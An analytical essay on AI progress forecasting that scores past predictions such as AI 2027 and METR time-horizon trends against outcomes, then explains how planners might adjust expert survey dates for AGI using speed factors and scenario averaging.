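The best-known forecast of fast AI progress is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a development predicted for ten months after publication would arrive after about fifteen.

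The clearest shortfall was in scores on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted, but its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. Later data raised the estimated pace to about 75% in July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised it to 70–90% in August.

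If events fall behind this scenario, that is weak evidence that its writers were too optimistic, because 2027 was their single most likely year and their median dates were later. Forecasts of arrival dates usually have a long late tail, so events should run behind a scenario based on the most likely year more often than ahead of it.

In November the comparison reversed on the measure that matters most to the scenario, AI's contribution to the speed of AI progress. METR had spent time inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model,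 the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%.

The estimate rests on evidence that outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. It would be premature to score *AI 2027* as too slow on this basis, though it is also no longer safe to call it too fast.

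Todd found that company leaders were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic. He estimates that what they predicted within six months typically took six to eighteen months. He calls this only slightly too optimistic, which is fair if the delay is never more than about a year. But if delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, something a leader predicts within five years could take fifteen. Nobody can yet tell which is true, because the leaders' predictions of human-level AI haven't come due.

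### Which groups did best

Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic about AI progress over the eighteen months he reviewed, with AI experts more accurate but still underestimating its pace. Experts also did better in the 2022 tournament, where they gave the AI outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. That order may not last, since by spring 2026 LEAP's superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than its experts on both time horizons and AGI.

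Any ranking of forecasters from a period of rapid progress favours those who always expect it, as Lerch and colleagues showed with their "extremist" forecaster. The AI Digest survey is a useful check on this bias, because its most bullish respondents were no more accurate than the rest at forecasting specific numbers.

Todd's account of his errors is more useful than the ranking. When he wrote his first forecasts in early 2025, he couldn't tell whether a speed-up that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often put his numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one, which then continued. He also gave too little weight to further acceleration and misjudged what a rise in a benchmark score means. By the end of 2025 he had stopped averaging the two trends and corrected how he interpreted benchmark scores, and his forecasts improved.

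### A trend break, a misread scale or one shared cause

METR's figures show a break in trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of acceleration from 2024. More recent estimates put the doubling time at around four months. Over eighteen months, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 6 and a four-month one by 23. A forecaster in 2024 who extended the long-run trend would have forecast far too low, even with sound reasoning.

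The speed-up doesn't seem to be an artefact of METR's method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have made growth look too fast while models were in the 2-to-30-minute range, but the best models had left that range by early 2025, and the horizon kept rising quickly afterwards.

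By spring 2026 the faster trend was two years old, so forecasters had less excuse for missing it. Doubling every seven months, as in the old trend, would take 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 or 3.5 hours at the end of December, almost exactly what LEAP's experts and superforecasters predicted. Doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours.

The experts' longer-range forecast implied even slower progress. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, which the old trend would reach in autumn 2027 and the new one early that year. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of about two and a half years, slower than anything in METR's record. These are medians of separate questions, so it's possible that no single expert held both views. The panel may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power. But critics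 of expert consensus describe this same pattern of forecasting less change than the existing trend implies, and an unforeseeable break in the trend can't explain it, because the forecast was slower than even the old trend.

Some of the surprise came from measuring steady progress in percentages. In Todd's example, a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard benchmark is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because each doubles the share of problems solved. A score above 50% cannot double, so odds show progress more clearly near the top of the scale. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 41% during the AI Digest survey, which multiplied the odds of solving a problem by about 34.

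| Method | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Same score as last time | 41% |
| Same number of percentage points a month | 70% |
| Same multiplication of the odds each month | 91% |
| Outcome | 94% |

On this reading, the 2026 leap mostly continued the earlier pace. But that depends on the starting score. If it is o3's 24%, the odds only about doubled in 2025 and then rose more than twentyfold in nine months, which looks like a sharp acceleration.

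Shared causes further reduce the amount of independent evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewarded for correct answers, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check answers in those fields. The same method therefore drove the results on FrontierMath, the Olympiad, the programming benchmarks and the proofs, as well as much of the rise in METR's time horizon. If the forecast errors on ten such questions have an average correlation of 0.7, the ten questions provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

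The record since 2022 probably contains two large surprises, the language models behind ChatGPT and the training methods that followed. Forecasters underestimated progress both times, which suggests bias, but an unbiased forecaster would do the same a quarter of the time. Counting by benchmark makes each surprise look like many separate failures.

### Benchmarks, revenue and the wider economy

Whether forecasts were too low or too high depended on how closely the question was tied to AI benchmarks. Forecasters were too low on test scores and AI companies' revenue. They were too high on public concern and, in the older Metaculus tournament, on computing and publications. Most expected no large effect on output and employment by now, and Todd, who shared that expectation, finds that they were right.

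METR gives several reasons why a long time horizon doesn't mean AI can do paid work that takes people that long. Its tasks are self-contained, mostly involve software, and come with clear tests of success. The people who set the human times didn't know the project, so they were slower than an employee who does. In its November update, METR had models design new tests for AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

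In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available in September, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, while the companies' internal figures come to about 12 and 9 minutes.

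This is a serious objection to reading benchmark trends as forecasts of useful work, and Naam adds that the gap has been growing. But his comparison leaves out Anthropic, which hasn't published similar data and may be ahead. Critics have also pointed out that real work includes some requests that nobody could fulfil. Even with a short horizon on messy work, AI could still have a large effect on AI research, where staff can break projects into pieces that it handles well.

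Revenue is harder to reconcile with the view that AI is impressive only in tests, since customers were spending about three times as much in July 2026 as at the end of 2025. This growth is compatible with the correct forecasts of little economic effect because it started from such a low level. Revenue of $100 billion a year is about a third of 1% of US output, too little to move national statistics. If it tripled each year, it would reach about 9% of that output in three years. The forecasts that no effect would show up by 2026 were right but easy to get right, and the record contains no scored forecast of when the effect will become large.

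## How far to correct an AI timelines survey

A planner who reads that experts expect AGI in 2050 can use the date as published, move it earlier, or treat it as one point in a much wider range. Informed people defend each choice, and the resulting estimates can differ by more than a decade.

### Three readings of the same date

The main argument for using the survey's date uncorrected is that every alternative is also a guess. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that "there is not an alternative to making guesses about the future". A government deciding whether to regulate AI is already acting on a guess about when it will arrive, and she thinks that many fairly well-informed people will often guess better than whoever is making the decision. Mullins's finding that older technology forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late gives her some support. But Grace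 calls the survey's numbers "rough estimates" and would often prefer that they prompt closer analysis.

The best case for moving dates earlier comes from Todd, who writes of almost every group he scored that "they expected AI to progress more slowly than it did". If people have repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress in their own field, their long-range dates may well be too late.

RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) prefer to widen the range. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, they advise planners to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Nobody can check how well calibrated AGI forecasts are, because none has resolved, and people in the same organisation who see the same data still disagree widely. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely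 it is, and Sarma and colleagues want planners to prepare for early AGI the same way. But budgets are limited, and anyone dividing money between preparing for 2030 and preparing for 2060 still needs at least rough probabilities.

### LEAP's answer as probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Combined with the dates they gave on the condition that it does, this implies roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These three estimates may be off because they multiply medians from two questions, and the median expert on one may not be the median expert on the other. An example with three invented panelists shows how large the error can be.

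| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median panelist's actual probability is 20%. Multiplying the medians would give the exact answer if the panelists ranked in the same order on both questions, with those who thought AGI more likely also expecting it sooner. Real panelists probably follow that pattern loosely, so 20%, 40% and 60% are reasonable as round numbers.

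### What a speed correction does

The simplest way to move a forecast earlier is to divide the wait by a speed factor k:

corrected date = survey date + (forecast date − survey date)/k.

LEAP's forecast of 2050 is 24 years after 2026. That wait falls to 16 years if progress is 1.5 times as fast as the experts expected, and to 12 if it is twice as fast. The table applies the same corrections to the other dates.

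| Chance of AGI | As published | 1.5 times as fast | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2039 | 2035 | 2032–33 |
| 40% | 2050 | 2042 | 2038 |
| 60% | 2065 | 2052 | 2045–46 |
| 80% | 2100 | 2075 | 2063 |

Doubling the speed also halves the gap between the 20% and 60% dates, from 26 years to 13. A planner who applies a single factor therefore gets a more confident forecast than the experts gave, despite correcting it because the experts had been wrong.

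The factor also has to compare actual progress with the progress the experts expected, not with past progress. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that, in METR's study of Anthropic, the company's models gained about 29 points a year on a combined index of test scores from October 2025, up from about 15. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. But LEAP's experts answered in spring 2026 and may have expected some of this speed-up. If they had assumed 1.5 times the historical rate, the right factor would be 1.9/1.5, or about 1.27, and the 24-year wait would shrink only to 19.

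The correction also assumes that the extra speed lasts for the whole wait. If progress runs twice as fast as expected for five years and then returns to the expected pace, those five years bring ten years of expected progress, and the wait is again 19 years instead of 12.

Scored forecasts don't imply a single factor either. The narrow tasks in the 2016 survey arrived at roughly the expected pace, which implies a factor of about 1. The famous open problem in mathematics implies about 15, because AI researchers expected it to take about thirty years and it took less than two. Applying that factor to LEAP's date would put AGI in 2027 or 2028. But people remember the mathematics forecast because it was so wrong, so a factor based on it would overstate the usual error.

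Better evidence for a correction factor would come from one panel's forecasts of many milestones whose deadlines have passed, including those AI missed. The milestones would need to depend on different advances, so that one new training method couldn't bring them all forward. No AI survey has such a record yet, but if one showed the milestones arriving early by a similar proportion, a planner could reasonably shorten that panel's longer forecasts too.

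### From benchmarks to whole occupations

Even a well-measured factor for benchmarks may not apply to AGI. Most of the tests in METR's index have clear goals and checkable answers, and 凤凰网 reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the questions are. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons why scores overstate how much useful work models can do, including that benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. When Epoch AI gave models its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, the best two scored 65% on average.

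AI has improved more slowly on broader tests of office work than on the hardest mathematics benchmarks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's answers to more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The odds of success therefore rose about 1.6-fold in five quarters, compared with 34-fold on FrontierMath during the AI Digest survey.

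Mertens and colleagues also found little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. They project success rates of 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 if the trend continues. That fast pace gives some support to people who think 2050 is too late. But the projection is for work of minimally sufficient quality, while LEAP's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional.

An occupation also combines tasks at which AI improves at different speeds. If the first 12 years of the 24-year wait are for abilities now advancing twice as fast as expected, and the last 12 are for abilities that can develop only afterwards, at the expected pace, the wait falls to 6 + 12 = 18 years. If the slower abilities develop at the same time and take the full 24 years, faster progress on the others doesn't shorten the wait.

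Physical work could be such a bottleneck for ESPAI's milestones, though not for LEAP's, which exclude it. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. HLMI requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people, so on this trend it would come long after 2047. Robot prices could break from this trend, as solar costs did, particularly if AI improves the design and manufacture of robots, but we can't tell from test scores in mathematics and coding whether that has started.

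### What past revisions can show

The revision test that economists apply to growth forecasts also works on the dates that experts forecast in AI timelines surveys. If experts use everything they know, the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable.

Strictly, this applies only to the probability of arrival by a fixed year. The median date should move later as years pass without arrival. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. When 2022 passed without arrival, the first 10% was ruled out, leaving 90%. Half of that is 45%, so with no other news the median should have moved to the year originally given a 55% chance, about 2044.

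ESPAI's date for HLMI moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all the questions stayed the same, so the wording can't explain the change. But two revisions will go in the same direction half the time by chance, and the date for full automation of labor moved later before it moved earlier.

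The first HLMI revision is also too small to mean much. A preliminary report, *2022 ai expert survey results* (2022), put the 2022 survey's date at 2059. The final analysis shifted that date by a year, as much as it had changed since the 2016 survey. The preliminary report describes the timeline as about eight years shorter because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were the time between the surveys.

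That leaves one large revision, made in the year after ChatGPT's release, when there was news to respond to. Five revisions in a row toward earlier dates would be better evidence, since they would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, provided each reflected different news.

Sarma and colleagues think the signal is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. This agreement makes it less likely that a flaw in one method explains the shift. But people using all three methods were watching the same AI systems improve, so the three shifts are mostly not independent evidence.

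Forecasters who publish more often give this test more data. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, revised its dates three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because new data on time horizons led him to cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. In August, Lifland and colleagues made their dates slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, they all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027.

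Three revisions in a row toward earlier dates would happen by chance one time in eight, so these forecasters may also have been adjusting too slowly. But they had specific new measurements each time, which would have led even an unbiased forecaster to predict earlier dates.

### Objections to moving the date

Moving a recent survey's date earlier may correct an error that the experts have already corrected. Todd says he had fixed his two main mistakes by the end of 2025, so a planner who adjusted his 2026 forecasts toward faster progress to make up for errors in his early 2025 ones would count the same evidence twice. Similarly, among LEAP experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%.

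But in the same spring survey, the median expert expected time horizons to grow more slowly than even the old trend implied, which suggests that the experts hadn't fully updated. It is therefore reasonable to correct LEAP's dates somewhat, at least for software, but by less than the errors of 2022 or 2024 would suggest.

Breaks in the trend can also delay AI, for example if governments restrict it or developers run short of chips or electricity. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Researchers' preferences are weak evidence of what governments will do, but they make a deliberate slowdown easier to imagine. The AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 explicitly assumes no substantial slowdown.

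Whether to add such delays depends on what the survey asked. ESPAI's HLMI question is conditional on science continuing without major disruption, so a planner who expects disruption has to allow for it separately. LEAP's question has no such condition, and its panelists also considered what might block AGI by 2040. Adding a delay to their dates could count the same obstacle twice, and a speed correction could also count the same progress twice.

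Slow adoption is a separate issue. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to use those products each happen at their own pace. They expect large effects on the economy to be "slow (on the timescale of decades)", as with electricity. Companies' experience so far fits this view. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found that over 80% of firms reported no effect of AI on either employment or productivity in the previous three years.

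This is a good reason not to treat a survey date as the date when jobs will disappear, but a much weaker reason to leave the survey date uncorrected, because ESPAI respondents estimate when machines could do the work, not when employers will use them. A planner concerned with employment should correct the survey date first and then add a separate estimate of how long adoption will take.

Past technologies may also be a poor guide to AI. AI already does part of AI research, whereas solar panels don't help design better solar panels. If that contribution grows, progress could keep speeding up, and any constant correction factor taken from energy or from earlier AI forecasts would be too small. But a technology that can do most of a job may take decades to do the rest of it. Setting the historical record aside therefore increases uncertainty in both directions rather than favouring earlier dates,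 because it also removes the main evidence that expert errors tend to balance out.

### Averaging over several speeds

A planner can allow for both faster and slower progress by averaging the probabilities for several speed factors. The table gives equal weight to progress at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the speed LEAP's experts expected. The weights are illustrative, and the calculation interpolates linearly between LEAP's dates.

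| AGI by | Expected speed only | Average over four speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 26% |
| 2050 | 40% | 45% |
| 2065 | 60% | 61% |

The correction raises the chance of early arrival by about a third but hardly changes the chance by 2065. The slow case, in which progress runs at half speed, offsets much of the effect of the fast cases, but it can't lower the early probabilities much because they were already small. For a planner worried about being unprepared, the rise in the early probabilities matters more than the shift in the middle of the range. Someone who thinks half-speed progress is unlikely can give that case less weight, which raises the later probabilities too.

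### Steps for reading the next survey

1. Write down exactly what has to happen, when the experts answered and what they had to assume. Turn any conditional date into a probability for the year that matters to the decision.
2. Find the answers to other wordings of the question. ESPAI's 2023 dates for automating every task and every occupation were 69 years apart, so a correction of five years is small compared with the effect of the wording.
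3. Check the same panel's short-range forecasts once their deadlines have passed, including those that were too high. Forecasts made since the last big advance are the most useful, because they show whether the experts have caught up.
4. Choose several speed factors, at least one of them below 1, and set their weights before calculating the result. Otherwise it is easy to adjust the weights until they give a date that already seemed right.
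5. Match each decision to the evidence it needs. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do, while help for workers can respond to changes in the job market.
6. Decide in advance what would force a rethink. Their examples include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research.
7. Before the next edition comes out, guess which way its date will move. Anyone who is confident that it will move earlier has a reason to use an earlier date now.
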